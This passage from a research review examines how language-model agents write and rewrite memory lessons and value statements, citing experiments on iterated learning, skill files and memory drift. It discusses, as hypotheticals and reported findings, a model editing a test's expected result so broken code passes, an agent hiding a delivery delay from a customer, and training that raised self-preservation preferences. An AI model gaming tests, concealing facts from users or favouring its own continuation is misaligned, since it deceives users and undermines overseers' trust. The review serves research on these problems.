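In the new version, a model guessed the rule, proposed a triple and received a yes or no on each of its 45 turns. Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of triples that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across the eleven set-ups, so every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its guess. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

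Three sizes of Qwen3 model were an exception to that correlation. They solved more games when they reasoned before answering, but their ratios fell. The largest model's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio dropped from 0.50 to 0.14. Longer reasoning improved its guesses even though the model tested them less critically.

Testing triples that fit the guess can be useful. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, such a triple can get a "no", which refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, for which these tests are least informative.

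They then tried two remedies developed for people. One prompt told the model to take a property of its last triple and test the opposite. The other told it to look for two complementary rules at once. Average success rose from 42% to 56%, but these figures match the average for only the six set-ups in which models reasoned before answering. In the other five, success averaged 19% without a remedy, 25% with the opposites prompt and 13% with the two-rule prompt.

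Training could also instil the habit. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own transcripts from games played with the opposites prompt. The fine-tuned model did better without that prompt at the number game and at working out which objects switched on a machine. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, it could retry up to five times after learning that its answer was wrong. The share of problems it eventually solved rose from 33% to 60%. A 32-billion-parameter version gained only seven percentage points, which could be due to chance.

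The way an agent explores also seems to affect its notes. *Evidence Over Plans* (2026) compared skills written by agents that kept refining one approach with skills written by agents that switched between approaches. The agents that switched wrote skills that helped other models much more, while several models performed worse with skills from the single-approach agents than with no skill.

In all these tasks, something outside the model could show that it was wrong. The agent that hid the delivery delay could also consider the opposite choice, telling the customer at once, but it would have only its own judgement to decide which was better.

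### When a means becomes an end

Developers reward coding models for passing tests because a program that passes usually works. As long as the programs that pass also work, a model that values passing tests for its own sake earns the same reward as one that values working software. Training may therefore produce a model that values passing tests for its own sake.

Suppose a model's trained preferences give three points for passing tests and one point for working code. In one attempt, it changes a test's expected result so that broken code passes, and earns three points. In another, it repairs the code but a faulty test still fails, so it earns one. If the model then reflects on which attempt to copy, it will choose the one in which it cheated. Its lesson might be "check what the tests expect before changing the code", which sounds sensible and contains no factual error. If it reflected further,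 it would make the same choice because it would apply the same preferences.

Reflection could still reach a different conclusion, because a trained model has many preferences. Suppose this model also subtracts four points for misleading a user, but did not consider that penalty while it was working. If it notices during reflection that the altered test misled someone, the cheating attempt's score falls to −1 and the honest attempt ranks higher. The model's preferences are unchanged, but it has now applied one it had overlooked.

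An explicit principle could have a similar effect. If the agent's instructions say that tests exist to check whether the software works, the model can compare its draft lesson with that sentence. It might also come across a new argument, such as that nobody would want the tests to pass if the program were useless. But an argument about what tests are for will change the model's preference only if that preference still depends on their purpose. A model that values passing tests for its own sake could agree with the argument and still prefer to pass them.

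*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides evidence that reflection can lead a model to act on a value it had neglected. Its experiments gave models an incentive to act against their own moral judgement. The two models that showed a gap between judgement and action moved back towards their judgement when asked to think about what was at stake before acting. An equally long task with no moral content had less effect. For one of the two, OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect, and a length limit cut off most of its reasoning before the end.

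This is encouraging if the models' moral judgement is sound. But the models returned to their own standard, so the same exercise could lead a model whose considered judgement is bad to act on it more reliably.

### More decisive, but not necessarily wiser

Training a model on its own moral reasoning can make its answers more consistent without improving its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model using rewards that the model gave to its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the model still tended to side with whoever was telling the story, even when it was given the same dispute from each side in turn. The rate of this moral sycophancy was 45.3% before training and 44.0% afterwards.

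Examples chosen for the purpose helped more than self-reward did. With four of them in the prompt and no training, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of reordered dilemmas, and its moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%. Four random examples also made it more consistent but left its sycophancy at 48.8%, so the improvement in judgement depended on what the examples contained.

Thinking for longer does not reliably settle a model's moral opinions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) made dilemmas progressively harder and ranked models by how much they favoured each moral value. The ranking for liberty hardly changed from one step to the next (a rank correlation of at least 0.98), but the ranking for fairness changed considerably (0.42 on average).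 Claude and GLM-4-Air kept nearly the same priorities throughout, while other models adjusted theirs.

Given these results, a model may have a firm prior on some moral questions and an unstable one on others, so its reflections probably don't all repeat a single trained value. Where the prior is unstable, a stored lesson could preserve whichever opinion the model happened to express at the time.

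### Agents that edit descriptions of their own values

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides the closest evidence on written values. Six models each started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). They could write a new prompt, try it in test conversations, and then save it or stop. Stroganov ran each model three times with no goal, three times with an instruction to make itself happier, and three times with an instruction to make itself better, for 54 runs in total.

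Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, starting with the first saved prompt. Stroganov also searched each final prompt for families of value words, then divided the number of families each pair of prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 0.59 for prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models, a modest difference but far too consistent to be chance.

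Stroganov then asked five of the six models about their values directly, without any editing, as the sixth was no longer available. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own direct answers than to any other model's. If the matches were independent and random, all five would match about once in 3,000 tries. The models' descriptions of themselves therefore reflected dispositions they already had, although these may have come partly from hidden instructions added by the companies that run the models.

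But the experiment gave the models very little else to write from. They received no completed tasks, user complaints or other outside evidence about which values served people well, so we cannot infer from the result whether models would discount such evidence if they had it.

The wording is also a poor guide to behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times and kept the shared value vocabulary. Stroganov compared answers written under successive versions of GPT-4o's prompts, and in all 20 comparisons a judge could not reliably tell which was better. The models were also uncritical of their own tests. Of 631 notes and explanations from the runs about self-improvement, none mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to random variation between answers.

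In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) wrote values for agents running on Claude Opus 5, which repeatedly improved a program for a geometry problem from a coding contest. They told some agents to favour openness, for example by preferring bold changes, and others to favour conservation, for example by reusing proven methods. When the software restored these instructions before every session, every agent in the openness group used a flexible search over shapes, and every agent in the conservation group used a simpler method based on columns. A written value can therefore change what an agent does without changing its weights.

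In another version, the agents could revise their statements. The table gives the average scores over ten runs:

| Starting statement | Fixed | Open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

Revision brought the two groups closer to the agents with no assigned values. Across all six starting statements, the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank to a third of its original size. This is consistent with the agents gradually restoring the model's default preferences. But the revised statements also grew several times longer and filled up with advice about the task, so the groups may have converged because they learned similar things about the contest problem. Liang and colleagues did not test the revised statements on other tasks, which would have helped separate the two explanations. The "values"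 were also mostly working styles, so the result provides little evidence about moral preferences.

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, gave moral boundaries to 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents competing for water in a simulated desert. Each agent had a fixed original profile and a current one that it could revise only when it reflected on its stored memories. Some characters were helpful and others ruthless. If agents drift back toward the model's trained values, ruthless characters should add limits that protect others more often than helpful characters add harmful ones.

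The results offer slight evidence of this, but the numbers are very small. In one run, the ruthless group gained nine boundaries, but only one remained after Ng and colleagues merged paraphrases and excluded boundaries that didn't protect other people. In a second experiment, the group gained two such boundaries at each of two settings and none at a third. Only eight of the 75 agents in that experiment revised their profiles.

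Self-deception was a more surprising theme, and the most common one in the main experiment. It was the subject of 27 of the 111 added boundaries, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The reflection prompt did not mention self-deception, so the theme may come from training. But each agent also saw its old and new profiles side by side and had to say whether it had changed, which may have encouraged such confessions. Ng and colleagues say they would need agents without assigned characters to tell these explanations apart.

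### The experiment that would settle it

No study seems to have compared the lessons that models with different trained values store from identical trajectories. To test this, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same model, one to value passing tests and the other to value reporting honestly on its work. The copies should be equally good at coding, so that any difference in their lessons comes from the preference. The researchers would ask each copy for its preference before it read any trajectories. Both copies would then write lessons from the same set of trajectories, all produced by a third model.

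The logs would come in three versions. One would contain only the test results, another would add a complaint from the user about a hidden bug, and the last would add the user's written rule never to alter a test. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What the log contains | Test-prizing writer recommends passing at any cost | Honesty-prizing writer does | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
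| Test results only | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| A complaint about a hidden bug | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| The user's written rule | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

The 50-point gap in the top row would show that the weights shape the lesson, but not that either writer had reasoned badly, because the test results do not determine which value should come first. The bottom row is more informative because the user has stated what they want, and both writers should report it in their lessons. A large gap there would mean that at least one of them had discounted a clear instruction in favour of its trained preference.

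A separate model with no special training would then use the lessons on new tasks. If the two writers read their own notes, any difference in behaviour could come from their weights instead of the notes.

The proposed experiment also needs a control for style. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on reasoning with matched content, worded either by Qwen3-32B or by a different teacher model. The teacher's wording produced stronger preferences for animal welfare and self-preservation. This result came from training, not memory, but it shows that wording can matter even when the content is the same. To control for this, a neutral model could rewrite every lesson in the same style, and the researchers could check whether the gap remained.

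*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) provides part of a method for testing whether values pass from one model to another through memory. It replaces the model behind an agent partway through a series of tasks and gives the new model either the full history, the history without the old model's reasoning, or a summary of each attempt. The test would also need old models with known differences in values.

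### When the trained values are good

Developers might welcome lessons that repeat a model's values. They train models to be honest and careful, and they do not want an agent to stop being so because one dishonest shortcut worked. An agent that rewrote its values after every persuasive message would also be easy to manipulate. In Stroganov's runs, no model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, manipulation or harm, even when it had no assigned goal.

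This argument is convincing for values that developers have good reason to trust. But the process that preserves honesty would equally preserve a preference for passing tests, and the agent may not be able to tell through reflection which it is preserving. Even a good general value can be wrong for a particular user. Suppose a cautious agent works with someone who wants it to work alone. If it then records "always ask before making changes", it has preserved its trained caution instead of learning from the user's correction.

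A model that writes a trained value into memory keeps a copy of something already in its weights. If the value is good, the copy adds little, because the weights already supply it on every task. If the value is bad and the developer later corrects it by retraining, the old notes may bring it back. The copy is most useful when a developer replaces a well-behaved model with a worse one and the notes preserve some of the earlier model's standards.

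Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, offers a small test of whether notes can outlast a correction. An agent began with a description of itself as careful, and a judge model scored its decisiveness at 2.0. Changing the description to a decisive one raised the score to 7.0. The agent then built up memories under the new description. When Tallam restored the careful description but left the memories in place, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the change remained:

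$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$

The agent's memories, however, came from conversations in which users repeatedly asked for speed and confidence. An agent that remembers such requests should be more decisive, whatever its description says. Tallam did not test a careful agent that had the same conversations, so we do not know how much of the remaining change came from the edited description and how much from the users' requests.

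## What repeated rewriting does to a lesson

Tallam's agent left its old memories unchanged, but many agents rewrite theirs. Claude's dreaming feature reorganises a memory store on a schedule, and ExpeL's writer rewords its rules as new attempts come in. By the tenth revision, the writer may be working from an earlier version of the lesson without seeing any of the attempts behind it. A bias in the writer that is too small to notice in one revision could then add up over many. Cognitive scientists had studied chains of this kind long before agents had written memories.

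### A chain of learners

In iterated learning, each learner sees only what the previous learner produced. For example, a child infers the grammar of a language from a limited sample of other people's sentences, then speaks sentences from which the next child learns.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule. The learners share a prior $p(h)$ over hypotheses $h$ and agree on $p(d \mid h)$, the probability of data $d$ under each hypothesis. Each learner also samples from its posterior, so it has a 70% chance of adopting a hypothesis that it considers 70% likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that a learner adopts $h$ converges along the chain to the prior probability $p(h)$, whatever the first learner believed.

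The proof is short. In one step, a learner with hypothesis $h$ produces data $d$, and the next learner adopts a hypothesis $h'$ after seeing $d$. The chance of moving from $h$ to $h'$ is

$T(h' \mid h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\, p(d \mid h)$

Suppose the chance of holding each hypothesis already equals its prior. After one more step, the chance of holding $h'$ is

$\sum_h T(h' \mid h)\, p(h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d) \sum_h p(d \mid h)\, p(h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\, p(d) = p(h')$

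So once a chain's distribution over hypotheses matches the prior, it stays that way. If every hypothesis can also produce every possible kind of data, the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. A standard result about such chains then guarantees that the prior is the only distribution that stays fixed, and that the chain approaches it from any starting point. An individual chain keeps switching between hypotheses, but the fraction of time it spends on each one approaches that hypothesis's prior probability.

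Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) confirmed the prediction with people in *Iterated Learning*. Each person learned how one quantity depended on another, then passed their answers on to the next learner. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), these chains converged on rising straight lines within one to four learners, whatever relationship the first person saw.

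### Two lessons and one signal

Suppose a model's prior gives 80% to lesson A and 20% to lesson B. In each round, the current learner passes on one signal, which points to the lesson it holds 70% of the time. The next learner sees nothing else. After a signal for A, Bayes' rule puts A at 90%. After a signal for B, A falls only to 63%. If the first learner holds B, the chance that the second holds A is therefore

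$0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.7 \times 0.63 = 0.71$

Repeating the step gives the chance of holding A in later rounds:

| Round | Starting from B | Starting from A | Starting from B, signal right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 71% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 79% | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

By the third round, it makes almost no difference whether lesson B is true or how good the first learner's evidence for it was. A more informative signal means this takes more rounds, but the result is the same. If the signal were right only half the time, the second learner would already hold A with a probability of 80%.

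Lessons about values may be close to that last case, because a log rarely shows which value should have come first. The formula suggests that a single rewrite could return such a lesson to the prior, but none of the experiments below tests this prediction on lessons about values.

The result also depends on how the learner chooses a lesson. A learner that always adopts the likelier lesson holds A from the first round onwards, even though its prior for A is only 80%, because A remains likelier even after a signal for B. If signals were right 90% of the time, the same learner would follow every signal, and its chain would hold A half the time in the long run, as if it had no prior.

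Some real writers resemble this learner more than the one in the theorem. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues set the writer's temperature to 0, so it chose the most probable next word instead of sampling.

### Keeping the original record

The theorem requires each learner to depend on the previous one. If the software keeps the original trajectories $d_0$ and the writer rereads only those each time, every version of the lesson is a new draw from $p(h \mid d_0)$. It does not depend on the previous lesson, so the theorem does not apply.

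Suppose the original record contains ten signals, seven for B and three for A. A writer with the same 80% prior for A should give A a 12% chance after reading the record, even on the hundredth rewrite. But if the software discards the record after the first lesson, and each later writer sees only one signal from its predecessor, the chance of holding A rises to 73% for the second writer and 79% for the third.

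Many agents fall between these cases because they read the old lesson alongside new attempts. Suppose B is true and each learner sees one signal from the previous learner and one from the world, each right 70% of the time. The chain then settles at 72% for A instead of 80%. New evidence helps but does not accumulate, because each learner passes on only one signal, however much its predecessors saw.

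Agents' notes also differ from the signals in the theorem because they usually state the lesson outright. A writer that copied each note word for word would never move towards its prior, and models do sometimes copy false notes that conflict with what they would otherwise answer. So whether rewriting pulls a lesson towards the prior depends on how much the writer reinterprets what it reads.

### Using a chain to measure GPT-4's priors

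If a chain settles on the learner's prior, running one should reveal that prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this on GPT-4, now an old model, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. For each task, they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with random sampling on.

In one task, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made another prediction from that age alone. The other tasks worked in a similar way:

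| What GPT-4 estimated | Where the chains ended |
|---|---|
| Men's lifespans, film earnings and running times, lengths of poems, baking times for cakes | The most common values matched those from chains of people |
| Reigns of pharaohs | More realistic values than people gave, since people overestimate them |
| How strongly a protein switches a gene on or off | A pattern similar to people's |
| How often a coin lands heads | Mostly close to never or always |
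| Arrival of superhuman AI, zero carbon emissions and a Mars colony | Median years of 2042, 2045 and 2050 |

Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4 with people by eye, because the human results were available only as charts. They also tested whether the prior from the gene task could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions of the same kind. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions from this prior correlated with the answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 for the gene-task prior and 0.72 for the flat prior, though the flat prior had a slightly smaller typical error. The chains therefore seem to have captured something about GPT-4's expectations, but this check adds only modest support.

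The coin result is odd, because hardly anyone expects a coin to land the same way every time. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require the model to believe this. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it has just seen. After seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 heads in 100. The program then flips a coin with a 70% chance of heads ten times and gets, say, eight heads, so the model next predicts 80. If the ten flips ever come up all heads or all tails, the model predicts 100 or 0, and the chain can never leave that answer.

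The expected share of heads stays constant from one round to the next, so chains that begin at 70% end at "always heads" 70% of the time and at "always tails" 30% of the time. The speed is easy to work out too. If $\theta$ is the model's current estimate, then with ten flips per round

$E[\theta'(1-\theta')] = 0.9\,\theta(1-\theta)$

This quantity is largest for a fair coin and zero for a completely biased one. After 12 rounds it has fallen to 28% of its starting value, so many chains will be at or near the extremes. A model with no prior expectation about a coin's bias could therefore produce much the same pattern as Zhu and Griffiths found.

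Cui and Yu's test varies the starting value, which should affect the final distribution if a learner repeats proportions but not if it samples from its posterior. They tested six models, but not GPT-4 itself. GPT-4o mini's chains depended on the start just as the formula predicts. The chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did not, and those of the two Claude models settled around the probability of a fair coin. In the lifespan task, every model converged on similar answers from every start, so that part of the original method looks sounder.

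A chain can pass this test without revealing the prior. GPT-4o ended near "always heads" from every start, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left only one extreme where a chain could get stuck. The learner in the earlier example that always picks the likelier lesson would also pass, and its chain would suggest a prior of 100% when the true figure was 80%. Failing the test is clearer evidence, because a chain that depends on its start shows that the learner is not sampling as the theorem requires.

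### Retelling a text fifty times

Lessons are prose, so experiments on retelling may be a better guide to memory than experiments on numbers. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models pass a text along a chain of 50 retellings. They used six models, 20 human-written texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new one, or continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

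They looked for attractors, which are values that a property tends towards wherever it starts. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$

The attractor is the value that the line leaves unchanged, $I/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the line's slope and $I$ is its intercept. The attractor's strength is $1-|s|$. In an invented example, texts that start at 500 characters end at 700, and texts that start at 1,000 end at 800. Then $s$ is 0.2 and $I$ is 600, so the attractor is at 750 characters and has a strength of 0.8.

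Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Attraction was stronger when the instruction left more freedom, so it was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase". Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly towards zero. The models also differed. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

A high strength means that the final value hardly depends on the initial one, but the final values can still differ from each other. If the final texts had random lengths, for example, $s$ would be zero and the strength would be 1. In some cases, a single attractor is plainly a simplification. With both sizes of Llama 3, the texts' positivity ended up clustered around two values.

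Perez and colleagues avoid calling these attractors priors, because their method does not assume that a model infers anything from the text. They did find, however, that instruction training moved the attractors for length and difficulty and strengthened the attraction towards low toxicity in the two models they compared with versions from before that training. Developers train for low toxicity, so this is the closest any of these chains come to a trained value. But toxicity concerns how rude a text sounds, and the result does not show what would happen to a written principle such as "tell the customer about delays".

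The effect of one retelling often didn't predict the effect of fifty. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, found something similar in people. They measured how 512 participants simplified patterns of words or coloured marbles, then calculated what would happen if learners repeatedly passed the results on. The long-run outcome did not correspond one to one with the biases measured in a single step.

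If freedom also increases the influence of a model's habits when it writes to memory, that influence should be stronger with a prompt for general lessons than with a prompt for an accurate summary. ExpeL's prompt is for general lessons, since it instructs the model to leave out the attempts behind a rule.

### When agents rewrite their own lessons

The most direct test on agents is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Zhang and colleagues chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. In these puzzles, which are based on ARC-AGI, the solver works out from examples how to transform one coloured grid into another. The model then went through the puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions in view, and updated its lessons after each. By the tenth pass, its accuracy with those lessons had fallen from 100% to about 54%. When it instead wrote its lessons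 from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved at least 18.

The solutions were correct, so bad attempts cannot explain the loss. But the starting figure of 100% probably overstates the fall, because these were puzzles the model had already solved, and a model can solve a puzzle once by luck. Over ten repeats, lessons written all at once gave 70.0% and lessons updated puzzle by puzzle gave 55.8%, a much smaller gap than in the first run.

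A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them on average, and it solved each at least once in ten runs. After its memory had been rewritten ten times, the average was 38.5%, and it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs. If the model had a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

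Long prompts were not the cause either. Padding the input to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points.

Newer models that managed their own memory also tended to improve at first and then get worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 28% of 50 new puzzles without memory, 40% at its best with memory, and 18% after 400 steps. GPT-5.5 went from 78% to 80% and then 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain, going from 40% to 58% and then 48%. Part of each drop from the peak is probably due to chance, because the best of several measurements is likely to include some good luck.

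Zhang and colleagues then changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its lessons after every puzzle. This comes close to testing iterated learning, because hiding the old lessons breaks the chain. The figures show accuracy on new puzzles after 400 steps:

| How the memory worked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| The writer could reword old lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
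| It could add and delete lessons, but not reword them | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No lessons, only the original solutions | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, as we would expect if each lesson had been distorting the next. But when the writer handled eight puzzles at a time, hiding the old lessons lowered accuracy in every available comparison. Seeing earlier lessons can evidently also be useful, perhaps because it helps the writer decide where new material belongs. The harm seems to outweigh the benefit when there are many small updates.

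Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information lost when the model first turns a solution into a lesson. But the 76.6% comes from solutions stored as program code. Solutions stored in ordinary language gave 70.4%, almost the same as the 70.0% from lessons the model wrote without seeing its old ones. The gap may therefore be due more to losing working code than to any fault in how the model generalised.

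### What went wrong in the lessons

Zhang and colleagues published some of the damaged lessons on their project page. One began with puzzles about objects inside a frame, then added instructions to find an object of the same shape outside the frame and copy its colour. Those steps belonged to two other types of puzzle. The writer had merged lessons that should have stayed separate, and no single type of puzzle needed the whole procedure.

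In other cases, a lesson lost the conditions under which it applied. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, one note recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for tasks that change the state of a substance, although many of those tasks require cooling. In the first round, GPT-5-mini's lesson for recolouring the largest object included the criterion "max size". By round 50, the lesson was to find the maximum of some numeric property, without specifying which one.

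The project page interprets this as drift towards the model's prior about what a good lesson looks like. The experiments do not establish that, because Zhang and colleagues never measured the prior. The stray parts of the merged lesson came from other puzzles the model had just seen, not necessarily from its weights. The loss of "max size" is harder to interpret. A preference for general-sounding advice could have caused it, but so could an instruction to generalise, or the gradual loss of detail in any lossy copying.

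A lesson that only loses detail becomes vaguer, whereas one that moves towards the model's prior should come to resemble a blank-slate lesson, meaning one the model would have written before it saw any solution. A researcher could collect blank-slate lessons first and compare each later version with them. It would also help to start several chains of rewrites from opposite lessons, as Cui and Yu did with coins, and to repeat them with a second writer whose blank-slate lessons differ. If the chains ended near their own writer's blank-slate lesson wherever they started, that would be good evidence that rewriting moves lessons towards the prior.

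### Lessons that come back through actions

A lesson can also affect the lesson that replaces it when the writer never sees the old version, through what Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. The writer infers the new lesson from behaviour that the old one helped to produce, which makes this process closer to iterated learning than rewording a note is.

Their analysis splits the process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the writer's material includes an attempt made with a flagged lesson in view, meaning one associated with lower success. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the new lesson is then flagged as well, and $\eta$ the chance that the software stores it. The chance that all three happen is

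$q\,\alpha\,\eta$

With invented values of 50%, 40% and 90%, this comes to 18%, but that figure alone does not show that one error caused the next. If 40% of all new lessons were flagged regardless of what the writer had read, the old lesson would have had no effect.

Anti-Persistence, which keeps records of attempts and deletes the advice drawn from them, tests part of this account. Wang and colleagues compared it with other kinds of memory across three models and three benchmarks:

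| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Attempts and lessons | 49.3% |
| Attempts, with temporary advice for each task | 59.9% |

Adding stored lessons to the attempts lowered success in seven of the nine combinations, so a shortage of information cannot be the only problem. But lessons can do harm without a loop. In a separate test on WebShop, the online shopping benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave an Anti-Persistence agent a fixed set of lessons that GPT-5.5 had screened, and its success rate fell from 56% to 44%. Because those lessons never changed, they must have lowered success directly, perhaps by distracting the agent or not suiting the task.

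Anti-Persistence does not completely break the loop either, because its temporary advice influences what the agent does, and the record of those actions stays in memory. To isolate error reproduction, a researcher could collect two sets of attempts at the same tasks, one with a false lesson in view and one without. A writer that had never seen the false lesson would then write lessons from each set. If the error reappeared more often in lessons from the first set, it must have passed through the agent's actions.

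Unlike the signals in the worked example, a recorded attempt also contains replies from the environment, which don't come from the old lesson. Those replies could keep the chain of rewrites from drifting toward the prior, provided the agent still tries things that might prove the lesson wrong.

Guo and colleagues found a comparable effect when they repeatedly trained copies of a small model on text from the previous copy. A measure of how systematically sentence structure matched meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding a random 30% of the text did not prevent the decline. Discarding the 30% that scored worst on tasks such as answering questions from the passage did prevent it, although a second language model did the scoring. The experiment changed the model's weights through training, so it is only indirect evidence about memory, but it suggests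 that passing on less text helps only if the text is selected for usefulness.

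## What stored lessons do when they are read back

A biased lesson matters only if it changes what an agent does on a later task. Studies of this effect seem to disagree. Some find that agents do worse with notes they wrote for themselves. Others find that agents do about as well when researchers scramble the notes. Still others find that agents copy false notes even when they could answer correctly without them. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what information the writer had and how specific the notes were.

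### Advice written before any attempt

Many agents can now load skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when a task calls for it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much skills help on 87 tasks with automatic checks, such as estimating flood risk or analysing hedge-fund filings. Skills that people had curated raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. For three of those combinations, the models also wrote skills for themselves:

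| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did 8 to 12 points worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. But they wrote those skills without attempting the task first. Their prompt told them to read the task, look through its files as needed and not solve it. A new session then attempted the task using the skills. The skills are therefore closer to a written copy of the model's prior than to lessons from experience.

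Bad advice also explains only part of the loss. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in ten of them the agent never opened or mentioned its new skills. An unopened skill should leave the score unchanged, yet these two agents lost the most. If missing runs were counted as failures, they could account for at most three of the 11.5 points Gemini lost. The 12 runs had extreme results, so the agents may have opened their skills more often in other runs. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that the agent needed for the task.

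When an agent did use its notes, it could treat a guess as a fixed rule. One task asked for the mass of an object in a 3D scan. The model wrote in its notes that the file's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both later attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answers were wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill warned against that assumption. The assumption was plausible, though, and the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well.

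Curated skills helped least in mathematics (9.7 points) and software engineering (11.6), and most in natural science (28.8). Li and colleagues suggest that training already covers the first two fields well. They did not measure this, and it fits poorly with the results without skills, where the models solved 42.0% of the natural science tasks and 37.6% of the software tasks.

### Advice written from results

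In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the models that wrote skills saw task attempts and their outcomes, evidence that the writers in SkillsBench lacked. Six models first attempted half of the tasks in each of five domains, which included household games, spreadsheets and software repair. A writer model listed what had worked and what had failed in each attempt, then merged the lists into one skill. The model that had made the attempts used this skill on the other half of the tasks. The six models, five domains and five writers made 150 combinations. The skill raised the score in 75% of them and lowered it in 25%.

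Some of the drops in score are probably noise. On ALFWorld, a household game, 47% of the skills lowered the score and the average change was only half a point. We would expect roughly the same if the skills had no effect. On spreadsheets and software repair, 13% of the skills lowered the score.

A writer with many attempts and their outcomes seems to produce equally useful advice for itself and for other models. In 25 of the combinations, one model made the attempts, wrote the skill and used it, and the average gain was 2.4 points. When one of the other four writers wrote the skill for the same models, the average gain was 2.6. A model's own performance on a task also didn't predict how much its skills would help. GPT-5.4 had the best spreadsheet score without help, but its spreadsheet skills helped the least.

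These results are compatible with the SkillsBench losses, because the writers here had graded attempts and the SkillsBench writers had only the task. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so someone would need to give the SkillsBench writers graded attempts to show that this was the decisive difference.

### Scrambling the lessons

An agent that scores higher with lessons may not be using their content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they read by altering the memories beforehand in four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank. In some runs they blanked the lessons, garbled key parts such as action names, swapped in unrelated advice or replaced the text with strings of symbols. In others they blanked the stored trajectories, shuffled their steps or substituted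 trajectories from unrelated tasks.

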